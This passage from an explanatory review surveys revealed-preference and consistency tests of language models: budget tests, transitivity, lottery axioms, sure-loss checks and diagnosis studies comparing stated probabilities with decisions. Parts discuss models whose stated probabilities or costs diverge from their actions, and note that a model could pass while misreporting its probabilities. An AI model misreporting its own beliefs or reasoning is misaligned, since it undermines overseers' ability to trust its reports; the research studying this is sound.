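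Wang's reasoning applies equally to people and machines, so it covers a utility function fitted to a language model's referrals. Under Wang's standard, an analyst who wants to explain those referrals must first say what the explanation is about, such as the weight given to each error or the symptoms the model used. The analyst then needs evidence that a weaker rival explanation could not also account for. A thousand more patients with and without S would increase confidence in the prediction, but a single patient with a stated probability of 0.3 might count against one of the two accounts.

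## Tests of whether choices are consistent

A researcher can check a model's choices for contradictions without knowing which choices are right. Andrews notes that a computer can easily generate many choice problems, and that nobody has to mark the answers. The best-developed test of this kind comes from the economics of shopping.

### The budget test

In a budget test, the chooser divides a fixed sum between goods, and the researcher repeats the exercise at different prices. Suppose a model has 10 points to spend on two goods and makes these purchases:

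| | Prices of the two goods | Model buys | Cost | Cost of the other bundle at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 units | 10 | 8 |
| Purchase 2 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 units | 10 | 8 |

In purchase 1, the model could have bought 4 units of the first good and 2 of the second, with 2 points left over to buy more. It bought 2 of the first and 4 of the second instead, which implies that it prefers that combination. Purchase 2 implies the opposite. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good can fit both purchases.

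The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids conflicts between purchases, including those that run through a chain of purchases. Economists say that bundle X is revealed preferred to bundle Y if the chooser bought X when Y cost no more, or if a chain of such comparisons leads from X to Y. The axiom requires that, if X is revealed preferred to Y, the chooser never bought Y when X was strictly cheaper.

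The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases obeys the axiom if and only if some increasing utility function makes every purchase the best the chooser could afford. His theorem also provides a way to check. A computer looks for two numbers for each purchase t, a utility u(t) and a positive value of money λ(t), such that for every pair of purchases s and t:

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle s − cost of bundle t, both at the prices of purchase t)

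In the example, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions. Each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, so no such numbers exist.

The critical cost efficiency index, also due to Afriat, measures how serious the conflicts are. It multiplies every budget by a number e between 0 and 1 before working out which other bundles the chooser could have afforded. The index is the largest e at which the conflicts disappear. Here the rival bundle cost 8 out of 10 points, so the index is 0.8. Roughly, the purchases fit a utility function if we allow the model to waste 20 percent of its budget. Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when the choices conflict, if a rival bundle cost exactly the whole budget, because the slightest cut to the budget then makes that bundle unaffordable. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties almost impossible.

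### Easy passes and test power

A model can get a perfect score without weighing anything. If it always spends everything on good 1, it buys 10 units in purchase 1 and 5 units in purchase 2. Ten units would have cost 20 points at the second set of prices, so the purchases don't conflict. Adding more budgets would never produce a conflict, so the index is 1. Someone who cares only about good 1 would choose this way, but so would a program that ignores the prices and never reads about good 2. Always spending half the budget on each good also scores 1.

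A pass also means little if almost any behaviour would pass. A test's power is its ability to catch choosers who lack the property being tested, and economists usually estimate it by simulating random choices. With the two budgets above, choices conflict only if the chooser spends less than a third of its points on the cheaper good both times. A chooser that splits its points at random does this one time in nine, so it passes 89 percent of the time. Adding more budgets makes the test harder to pass by luck because there are more opportunities for conflict.

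### How language models score

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first budget test of a language model, on GPT-3.5. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, and the researchers repeated this 100 times for each of four kinds of choice. They also tested 347 people. The test had ample power, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers broke the axiom. These are the average values of the index:

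| Choice between | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for another | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people under the original wording, which gave prices as "1 point = X units". Its consistency fell sharply when the researchers wrote the same prices as "Y points = 1 unit", and it also fell when they replaced free allocation with a menu of 11 options. People's consistency fell too, but by less. Stable preferences over meat and tomatoes shouldn't depend on which way round an exchange rate is written.

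Chen and colleagues checked that GPT-3.5 was not just putting everything on one good. Under the original wording, it bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose, with average rank correlations between −0.95 and −0.99. But a simple rule could produce the same behaviour. If the prompt gives the rates as 3 units of A per point and 2 units of B per point, the model could copy those numbers and split its 100 points in the ratio 3 to 2. These purchases maximise the utility function √A + √B, so the rule never breaks the axiom. The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5's choices come close to this one in all four domains, with exponents between 0.47 and 0.52 (a square root is an exponent of 0.5) and almost equal weights on the two goods. These results don't prove that GPT-3.5 copied the numbers, but copying would also produce a near-perfect index and a well-fitting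 utility function.

Later models, at least the large ones, are less sensitive to how questions are posed. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests in two of the four domains with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 however the researchers posed the questions. The small models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 when they answered one question at a time, but much lower when a single prompt contained all 25 questions. Qwen's index for risky assets, for example, fell from 0.980 to 0.739. Multiple-choice menus also lowered both small models' scores.

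The evidence on role prompts conflicts. Wang and colleagues told models to act as people of various ages, sexes, education levels, ethnicities and occupations, and found no significant effect on the index. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" and "economist" substantially reduced compliance with the axiom. The roles, models or tasks could explain the difference. Roles can also change what a model chooses even if they don't affect its consistency. In games about sharing money and taking risks, Wang and colleagues found that personas significantly changed the models' decisions in 36 percent of comparisons. The index would not change if the new choices were as consistent as the old ones.

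All these tests used only two goods, which makes them easier to pass. With two goods, any inconsistency appears as a conflict between two purchases, but with three or more, every pair of choices can be consistent while a longer sequence forms a cycle. Andrews expects the axiom to be harder to satisfy in richer settings, and data from models are cheap enough to make such tests practical.

### Transitivity

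Tests of transitivity, unlike budget tests, don't assume that the chooser prefers more of each good to less. A chooser breaks transitivity if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could charge such a chooser a small fee for each swap to an option it prefers, and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Economists call this argument the money pump.

Because models' answers vary from run to run, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used two versions of transitivity that allow for random variation. Write P(AB) for the probability of choosing A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity holds if, whenever P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least one half, P(AC) is too. The mixture model instead supposes that the chooser draws a transitive ranking at random each time and follows it. For up to five options, this is possible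 exactly when every three options satisfy

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

If a model chooses A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time each, and A over C 60 percent of the time, its choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. They don't fit the mixture model, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is above that model's limit of 1.

Song and colleagues gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 pairs of gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning 4.75. Some of the gambles came from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky on intransitive choices in people. The researchers used five sets of gambles, six ways of writing them and ten random seeds, and collected 60,000 choices. Only 11 of 600 statistical comparisons showed substantial evidence against transitivity. Seven of these came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six involved the same format, with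 chances written as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign. All 11 came from versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions, and none from the base models.

These results don't establish whether the base models have better-ordered preferences or hardly responded to the gambles at all. Song and colleagues calculate that only 12 percent of all possible sets of choice probabilities among five options satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and only 5 percent satisfy the mixture model. But one of the sets that satisfy both is 50 percent for every pair, so a model that chooses by coin toss would pass. So would a model that always picks the gamble on the left, because the researchers showed each pair in both orders and combined the results.

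### The lottery axioms

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on several families of models. To test completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped, and counted a model as complying if it chose the same option both times. One choice was between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. To test transitivity, they took three options and asked the model to choose between each pair. In one moral example, the options were lying, telling the truth and staying silent when a life was at stake.

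The continuity test compared a certain $20 with a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, as p rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched between the certain sum and the gamble only once. The independence test checked whether a model that preferred $30 to $20 also preferred a 67 percent chance of $30 to a 67 percent chance of $20 when both gambles otherwise paid $10.

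Across model families and sizes, models that reasoned in writing before answering complied with the consistency requirements more than models that did not. Tak and colleagues conclude that economic or game-theoretic uses of non-reasoning models lack a sound basis, since those models often fail even basic requirements. The result is less informative about the reasoning models' own preferences, because the continuity and independence prompts told them to maximise their monetary gain. A model that can multiply and follow instructions will pass those two tests regardless of what it would choose without that instruction.

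A further experiment left the goal open. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, chose between certain sums of $10 to $100 and gambles worth 5 to 15 percent more or less on average. It switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff exceeded the certain sum. But when the researchers told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled. Never gambling is perfectly consistent, and fear and other emotional prompts lowered the model's score on the axioms only modestly.

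*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies the completeness axiom through an index, defined as the probability that the model's output is one of the options on the menu. At any temperature above zero, the softmax formula gives every token some probability, so the index can't reach 1 unless the software blocks all the other tokens. Song and colleagues restricted their models to a single token because some base models otherwise rambled. This makes the data usable but removes the evidence that a model had no settled answer.

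### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared the risky choices of 20 models and 360 people. They used only three pairs of gambles, but varied the order of the options, whether outcomes were described as gains or losses, what kind of explanation they asked for, and whether they stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. They asked each model every question ten times and measured how closely its choices matched those of an ideal chooser that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff.

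The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with the ideal chooser's. The correlations for the conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were all below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, largely because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the average-payoff rule. The conversational models' choices did not closely match people's either, with correlations of at most 0.42. These models were also more sensitive than people to the order of the options and to whether the prompt described gains or losses.

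Ge and colleagues compared open-weight models with and without extra training in mathematical reasoning, and traced much of the difference to that training. This fits the results, since the ideal chooser's rule is a short calculation. When they replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs, every leading model moved away from the ideal, and the conversational models moved by far the most.

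The study also shows that a formula can predict a model's choices well even when one of its parameters is misleading. Ge and colleagues fitted a four-parameter formula to each model's choices. A loss parameter of 1 means no special sensitivity to losses, and higher values mean greater sensitivity. For GPT-5.1, the formula predicted new choices almost perfectly, and the loss parameter came out at 1,000, the largest value allowed. Yet describing outcomes as losses barely affected GPT-5.1's choices, although a value of 1,000 would imply extreme loss aversion. Ge and colleagues warn that several parameter settings may fit the same data and advise against treating the fitted values as precise estimates.

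### Probabilities and sure losses

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti devised a consistency test for stated probabilities in the 1930s. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent probability that a patient needs emergency care and, in answer to another question, a 50 percent probability that he does not. If it treats these numbers as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he needs care, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the model spends $1.10, gets $1 back and loses 10 cents whether or not the patient needs care.

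De Finetti's theorem is that a set of stated probabilities obeys the laws of probability if and only if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Finding the most damaging combination is a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly:

sure loss = the largest value, over all sets of stakes adding up to at most 1, of the bettor's profit in the worst case

Stakes can be positive or negative, depending on which side of the bet the bettor takes, and their absolute values add up to 1. In the example, the sure loss is 0.05 because the bettor makes 10 cents on two $1 tickets. The sure loss is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. To calculate it, the researcher needs to know how the events are logically related, but not which of them happened.

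Probabilities can be coherent but useless. If a model gives every patient a 50 percent chance of needing emergency care and a 50 percent chance of not needing it, no set of bets at those odds would guarantee that it loses money, even though its forecasts use no information from the patients' notes. But in practice, coherence and accuracy seem to go together. Andrews describes a 2025 study by Paleka and colleagues that tested forecasts of logically related events, such as an event and its negation. They found substantial inconsistencies, even in models that reasoned at length, but more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate.

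In training, Andrews would use the sure loss and how far the efficiency index falls below 1 as penalties for inconsistency. A researcher would fix a role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that a model playing a grocery shopper and a model playing an investor should agree. If the model chose differently under two wordings of the same problem, that would count as a violation. One risk is that a model could reduce the penalty by learning an empty rule, such as always buying the same good.

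A model might also have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences but fail to use the one in the service of the other. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a theorem in 2015 that covers this case for choices among investments whose payoffs depend on an uncertain event. Andrews found no study that had applied it to a language model. (Researchers have instead asked models for their probabilities and compared the answers with their decisions.)

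### Do larger models have coherent values?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' preferences are consistent in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They made models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 510, on subjects from personal finances to global politics, and fitted a utility function to the answers. The preferences were largely transitive and stable over repeated trials, and they were more coherent in larger, more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge with scale, and that researchers should study and control them.

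One objection to these tests is that a model forced to answer "A" or "B" will appear to have a preference even if it has none, so the format guarantees that its preferences look complete. The order of the options also strongly affects conversational models' answers. Researchers usually correct for this by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results, so a model that always picks the first option is recorded as choosing each option 50 percent of the time. This is arguably the right result, because picking the first option is one way to break a tie, but the average hides the effect of order, which matters to anyone who asks the question only once.

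Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They argue that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the original outcomes and had a language model write three better and three worse versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. For example, a poor-quality generator might become an excellent one. They compared every step with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A ladder passed against a given outcome if the model being tested never chose a higher step less often than a lower one.

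Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 percent. When comparing two steps directly, the models picked the better one about 97 percent of the time, so they recognised the ladders' order. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54 percent for the larger Mini and 41 percent for the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised these figures to 58, 74 and 59 percent, though it lowered the rate for another model, GLM-4.5.

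This is good evidence that earlier tests overstated how coherent models are, but the pass rate could be too high or too low. A single small dip in an otherwise rising curve counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart, in which case the failure reflects a flaw in the ladder. They argue that the failures are not just noise because they cluster in contested subjects such as religion and personal freedom. However, only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and three were about personal freedom.

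A model can also pass this test if its choices don't respond to the improvements, because a flat curve never dips. A shopper can pass the budget test in the same way by ignoring prices. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80 percent, but its average choices hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top, and it had the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically detectable trend, 58 percent. Some of its passes may therefore have come from not responding to the improvements.

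The results still support part of the original claim, because the models respond to better and worse outcomes in a fairly stable way. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 80 percent of the comparisons and tested it on the rest. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't, the formula ranked them correctly about 92 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent after the researchers shuffled the steps. But the ladders cast doubt on whether the models' responses form a complete ordering, and whether that ordering improves with size.

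### The St Petersburg game

Even if a model's choices look both consistent and human, they may not have human-like causes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, studied this with a gamble that has puzzled mathematicians for three centuries. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The average payout is

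(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

which is infinite. People nevertheless offer only small sums to play.

At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models that Huang and colleagues tested also named a finite price, with a median of $10. In one version of the game, the researchers then capped the number of tosses at 20, which lowered the average payout to $21. They say a human-like player would offer less than that, but 26 of the 28 models gave the average payout as their price.

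The two sets of bids are hard to reconcile. The full game pays at least as much as the shortened one however the coin lands, so a consistent player who prefers more money to less should not bid more for the shortened game. But the median bid for the full game was $10, and nearly all the models bid about $21 for the shortened one, so many of them must have bid more for the shortened game.

Other versions gave more mixed results. The researchers told models they had $10,000 and could play 100 times, so they could afford at most $100 per game. About half the models offered the full $100. When the prompt gave the player a low-, middle- or high-income job, no more than six models raised their bids steadily with income. Adding the instruction "Imagine you are a human" increased the number of human-like responses from 13 to 27 out of 112, but left most responses in the same category as before.

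Huang and colleagues describe this as a failure to share human decision mechanisms. They inferred the mechanisms only from bids, and took their standard of human-like behaviour from earlier research without giving people the same prompts. They also switched off written reasoning for most of the models. Still, their results show that the cautious bids in the original game don't reflect a general caution about risk, because the bidding is largely no longer cautious when the game has a finite average payout.

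Several processes could produce this pattern. A model might calculate the average payout when it is finite and otherwise bid a small, reasonable-sounding number. Or it might repeat the usual answers to the famous puzzle, having seen them many times in training, and calculate only when the game is unfamiliar. An unfamiliar game with an infinite average payout would help distinguish these explanations, since only the first predicts a small bid.

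## Medical tests that compare stated probabilities with actions

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (since revised and retitled *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*), Yamin and colleagues developed a detailed test of whether a model's reported probabilities fit its decisions. They ask for the probabilities and decisions in separate conversations because a model that has just written "30 percent" might choose an action to match.

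The researchers test only whether a roughly rational chooser could hold the model's reported beliefs and make the same choices. Such a chooser usually takes the option with the highest expected utility, and sometimes lapses in ways unrelated to whether the patient is ill. The researchers assume nothing about how the model weighs one error against another, and the reported probabilities can pass the test even if they are inaccurate.

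### Sufficiency and monotonicity

A chooser of this kind has to meet two conditions, which we can call sufficiency and monotonicity. Sufficiency means that, once we know the reported probability, the action tells us nothing more about who is ill:

chance of the action, given the reported probability and illness = chance of the action, given the reported probability and no illness

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 0.3 probability of being ill. It diagnoses 100 of them as ill, and 45 of those are. It diagnoses the other 100 as healthy, but 15 of those are ill. In all, 60 of the 200 are ill, so 0.3 is exactly right for the group. But the model diagnoses illness in 75 percent of the ill patients and only 39 percent of the healthy ones, so its diagnoses partly distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same probability. Because the model never saw who was ill, its diagnoses must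 use information in the notes that the reported probability left out.

If a rational chooser believed its stated probabilities, the notes would affect its choice only through those probabilities, because its expected losses depend on the notes in no other way. Risk aversion can't explain a failure either. Even a chooser that exaggerates small probabilities treats two patients with the same probability alike, apart from random lapses.

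Monotonicity means that choices shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. With only two actions, the model should diagnose illness more often, or at least no less often, in patients it rates as more likely to be ill. With three, each action a gets a number d(a), which says how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. The average of these numbers must never fall as the probability p rises:

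average at p = the sum, over the actions, of (share of choices at p that are a) × d(a)

Let d be 1 for diagnosing illness, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for diagnosing health. If a model's choices at a reported probability of 0.2 are 10 percent "ill", 40 percent "defer" and 50 percent "healthy", the average of d is 0.3. If they are 50, 30 and 20 percent at a reported probability of 0.6, the average is 0.65, so the condition holds for these two groups. The researchers don't know the true values of d, so a computer searches for values that satisfy the condition, and a model fails only if there are none.

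### What the test can settle

The revised paper includes a theorem that such a test can show nothing beyond whether these two conditions hold. The theorem assumes that we know the reported probability, the action and the true diagnosis for every patient, but nothing about the model's utilities. A roughly rational chooser who believes the reported probabilities could then have produced this record if and only if both conditions hold.

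As shown above, a rational chooser satisfies sufficiency, and comparing its best choices at different probabilities shows that it also satisfies monotonicity. To prove the converse, that any record meeting both conditions could have come from a rational chooser, the researchers construct one. They give it the model's reported probabilities as its beliefs and have it take each action as often as the model did at each probability. Monotonicity guarantees that some combination of utilities and lapses makes those frequencies the chooser's best response. Sufficiency guarantees that its actions relate to illness as the model's do. No analysis of the same record could then tell the chooser and the model apart. A stricter test needs either an assumption about the utilities or a different kind of data.

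A model can still pass while misreporting its probabilities. If it reported half of every probability it used, it would pass, because halving keeps the same patients grouped together and in the same order. The analyst would infer the wrong costs, since different combinations of beliefs and costs can explain the same actions. The researchers give a more extreme example for sufficiency, an agent that reports random numbers and also acts at random. Its actions carry no information about who is ill, so it satisfies the condition.

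A model can also fail the test without deliberately concealing anything. For example, a model might work with probabilities of 0.2 for some patients and 0.4 for others, report all of them as "about 0.3", and diagnose illness only in the second group. Among patients rated 0.3, those it diagnoses would be ill 40 percent of the time and the rest 20 percent, even though the model had only rounded its probabilities. Random variation in the reports has the same effect, and it was substantial, with an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points when the researchers repeated a question. If a model's actions follow a steadier quantity than its reports do, it should fail an exact test of sufficiency given enough data, even if it isn't hiding anything on purpose.

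### Results from four diagnosis tasks

The researchers tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. Each task had 200 patients, and the researchers gave each model every patient's description five times. A typical description was of a man aged 50 to 69, in hospital, whose heart tracing showed one prolonged interval. The researchers asked the model whether it could make a decision, and then what it would decide if it had to. They counted a "no" to the first question as a deferral.

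The first check of sufficiency used a statistic called conditional mutual information, which is zero when sufficiency holds exactly. Its 95 percent confidence interval was above zero for all 16 combinations of model and task, so every combination failed the check.

They then measured how large the failures were. They trained one program to predict a model's action from its reported probability, and another to predict it from the reported probability and the true diagnosis. The table gives the percentage by which knowing the diagnosis reduced the prediction error:

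| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Infant crying | 14.8 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fever | 12.7 | 4.7 | 22.8 | 8.4 |
| Diabetes | 2.8 | 0.2 | −2.4 | 12.3 |

For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the reduction was below 5 percent in three of the four tasks, so its reports contained most of what its actions revealed about illness. The gap between its reports and actions was much wider with minimal reasoning. In four of the 16 combinations, the reduction was negative or small enough to be due to chance. One of these was Llama on infant crying, which had the largest violation according to the first statistic. The conclusion that every combination failed is therefore less certain, at least where knowing the diagnosis barely helped.

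A model might have a good reason to treat two patients with the same probability differently, such as missing an illness being worse in a younger patient. The researchers therefore gave both prediction programs the patient's features as well. The reductions usually shrank, which is consistent with this explanation, but remained statistically significant in 12 combinations. These remaining reductions are hard to interpret because the language model saw only those features. Once a program makes full use of them, the true diagnosis can't help to predict the model's action, whether or not the model is rational. The remaining reductions more likely reflect how much the programs failed to learn from 200 patients.

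Systematically high or low reports do not explain the failures. The researchers adjusted each report to match how often illness occurred among cases with similar reports, and all 16 combinations still failed. The violation grew in 15 of them, perhaps because the adjustment merges neighbouring probabilities, which discards information.

The models did better on monotonicity. Nine combinations met it in a strict form, in which the average rises whenever the mix of choices changes. Six met only the weaker form described above, and Llama on fever met neither. The first version of the paper compared the actions two at a time. There, the balance between "ill" and "healthy" moved significantly in the wrong direction only for Llama on diabetes, but comparisons involving deferral showed violations in eight combinations. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations in any task. The results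 for Llama may differ between the two versions because the later test allows any utilities, including perverse ones under which a diagnosis of diabetes is worth more to a healthy person than to a sick one.

A model's stated probabilities can also fit its actions while contradicting one another. If a patient's weight is unknown, the probability of diabetes should equal the average of the probabilities for each weight category, with each category counted in proportion to how likely it is. The researchers asked the models for all of these numbers. The models' answers typically departed further from this rule than those of a statistical program trained on the true probabilities. Models whose stated probabilities best fitted their actions did not reliably follow the rule more closely.

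### One belief behind many answers

If a stated probability is a noisy reading of an underlying belief, asking many different questions about the same patient should reveal that belief more clearly. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects. In the medical cases, the decision was whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision under stated conditions. A rational chooser should make the same decision whether told to act if the probability is above one third, told to count a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet at two-to-one odds.

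Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

where α and β are the same for every patient but differ between questions. They fitted the formula on one set of cases. For new cases, they estimated z from the model's probability answers alone and used it to predict the decisions.

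For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80 and 95 percent of pairs of answers in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number per case or using more flexible curves did not detectably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate even when Smolin and Wilder applied the formula to a type of instruction, such as bets, that they had left out when fitting it. Wording strongly affected some weaker models, whose answers to different versions sometimes followed the same hidden number but on inconsistent scales.

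These predictions concern new cases, so they are stronger evidence than a good fit to old ones. They also suggest that sufficiency fails so easily because any one report measures z imperfectly. But z could be a running total of alarming phrases rather than an estimate of risk. Smolin and Wilder claim only that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting behaviour.

They also let a model reason for a while, copied the conversation, and questioned each copy separately. The model's beliefs shifted meaningfully as it reasoned, so a probability taken from a fresh conversation may differ from the one the model holds when it decides.

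### Fitting costs to diagnoses

A model can satisfy sufficiency and monotonicity under many different costs. To estimate which costs fit best, Yamin and colleagues used the same four tasks and four model settings in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They started from the expected costs in the clinic's referral problem, which are (1 − p) × F for diagnosing illness, p × M for diagnosing health and D for deferring. They then assumed that a model is more likely to take a cheaper action:

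probability of action a = exp(−expected cost of a) ÷ the sum of exp(−expected cost) over the three actions

This formula has the same form as the softmax, but here it is an analyst's assumption about how the model chooses. If p is 0.3 and F, M and D are 2, 6 and 1, the expected losses from diagnosing illness, diagnosing health and deferring are 1.4, 1.8 and 1, and the predicted frequencies of these choices are 32, 21 and 47 percent. A computer searches for the values of F, M and D that make the model's actual choices most probable, using the reported probability as p. Only the ratios M ÷ F and D ÷ F are meaningful, because a model with proportionally larger values of F, M and D and equally enlarged lapses would choose in the same way.

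The researchers also asked each model for the costs, once for the illness in general and once for each of a set of patients. They then calculated how often the model's decision was the cheapest one under each set of costs:

| Model | Costs it gave in general | Costs it gave for the patient | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
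| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

For every model, fitted costs described the decisions better than the costs the model gave, though only barely for Llama. The researchers fitted and scored them on the same decisions, which favours them, but probably only slightly, because there are just three numbers to adjust and at least 200 decisions for each model and task. A more serious problem is that fitted costs may score highly just because a model nearly always gives the same answer. When GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, its fitted costs matched 99 percent of its diabetes decisions, while the costs it had given matched none. A nearly constant answer would produce this pattern, and the rule "always give that answer" would match the decisions just as well without any probabilities or costs.

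The wording of the question matters too. The researchers told the model that it was helping to design a diagnostic system and asked what the relative costs "should be". A doctor could sincerely say that missing an illness should count ten times as much as a false alarm and still act as though it counted twice as much. The mismatch shows that we can't infer the relative costs a model acts on from its answer to this question. It is weaker evidence that the model misdescribes itself, because the researchers didn't ask about its past decisions.

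### Models that almost always defer

Several of the fitted values of D were close to zero because some models deferred nearly every time. If D is close to zero, deferring is the best action for almost every patient, whatever the values of M and F. If a model always deferred, we could infer only that D is low, not how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. When a model nearly always defers, the estimate of M ÷ F depends on the few patients it did diagnose.

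The low values may also result from the prompt. The researchers asked whether the model could decide if the patient was likely to have the illness, without presenting "defer" as an action with consequences. A model might answer no simply because three or four facts about a stranger are not enough to decide. In that case, the answer would not show that the model sees little downside to deferring.

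Random errors in the reported probabilities change the estimates only slightly. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the reports by about 10 percent on average, the typical cost ratio changed by 1 to 2.5 percent. Averaging five reports per patient changed it by less than 2 percent. Neither check covers a model that consistently understates or overstates risk.

### Supplying a probability

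In another version of the task, the researchers added a probability to the patient's description before asking for a decision. This was either the reference probability for that kind of patient or the one the model had reported in a separate conversation. If a model already decides by applying fixed penalties for mistakes to its own probability, giving that probability back to it should not change its decision.

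When the prompt included the models' own stated probabilities, the models deferred less, as though the cost of deferring had risen, and their decisions became much easier to describe with a set of costs. Newly fitted costs matched 100 percent of decisions by GPT-5 with high reasoning, 95 percent by DeepSeek, 87 percent by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85 percent by Llama.

This result is hard to reconcile with each model applying a fixed set of costs to every patient. The models may have made their ordinary decisions without using a probability, and started to use one only when the prompt included it. But the prompt called the number an estimate without saying where it came from, so a model could reasonably treat it as a second opinion that agreed with its own view, and become more willing to diagnose. The experiment shows that the fitted costs depend partly on the decision prompt, but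 not which of these explanations is right.

Yamin and colleagues then tested whether fitted costs could forecast the effect of a new prompt. They calculated how much supplying the reference probabilities should reduce the total cost of a model's errors if its own costs stayed the same. The forecasts had a slight negative correlation with the actual reductions (−0.26). When the researchers allowed the model's costs to change, the correlation rose to 0.75. This is weaker evidence of forecasting ability because they estimated the new costs from the same decisions they were trying to explain.

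### Stating the costs

An operator could also state the desired costs in the prompt. In the diagnosis tasks, the fitted cost ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, though some moved too little or too far, and a minority moved the wrong way. Forecasts that assumed a model would adopt the stated costs exactly and keep its reported beliefs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. Separating beliefs from costs therefore helps somewhat in predicting the effect of this kind of prompt.

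Stating how bad each error is allows a stricter test than the theorem does, because it removes the uncertainty about utilities. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests six small Gemma and Qwen models this way, using 200 cases from 20 datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and education. One case describes a student who has failed every course, and asks whether to offer academic support. Missing a future dropout is defined as ten times as bad as giving unnecessary support, so the right choice is to offer support whenever the probability of dropping out is at least about 9 percent. The model states its probability and its action together, so researchers can check whether the action matches the probability.

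This design separates two faults, and the untrained models had both. A model may change the probability it states when the stakes change, even though the evidence is the same, or it may take an action that doesn't follow from the probability it has just stated.

Some of the apparent change in probability is only sampling noise, so Yamin and colleagues calculated how much to expect from a model whose belief stays the same:

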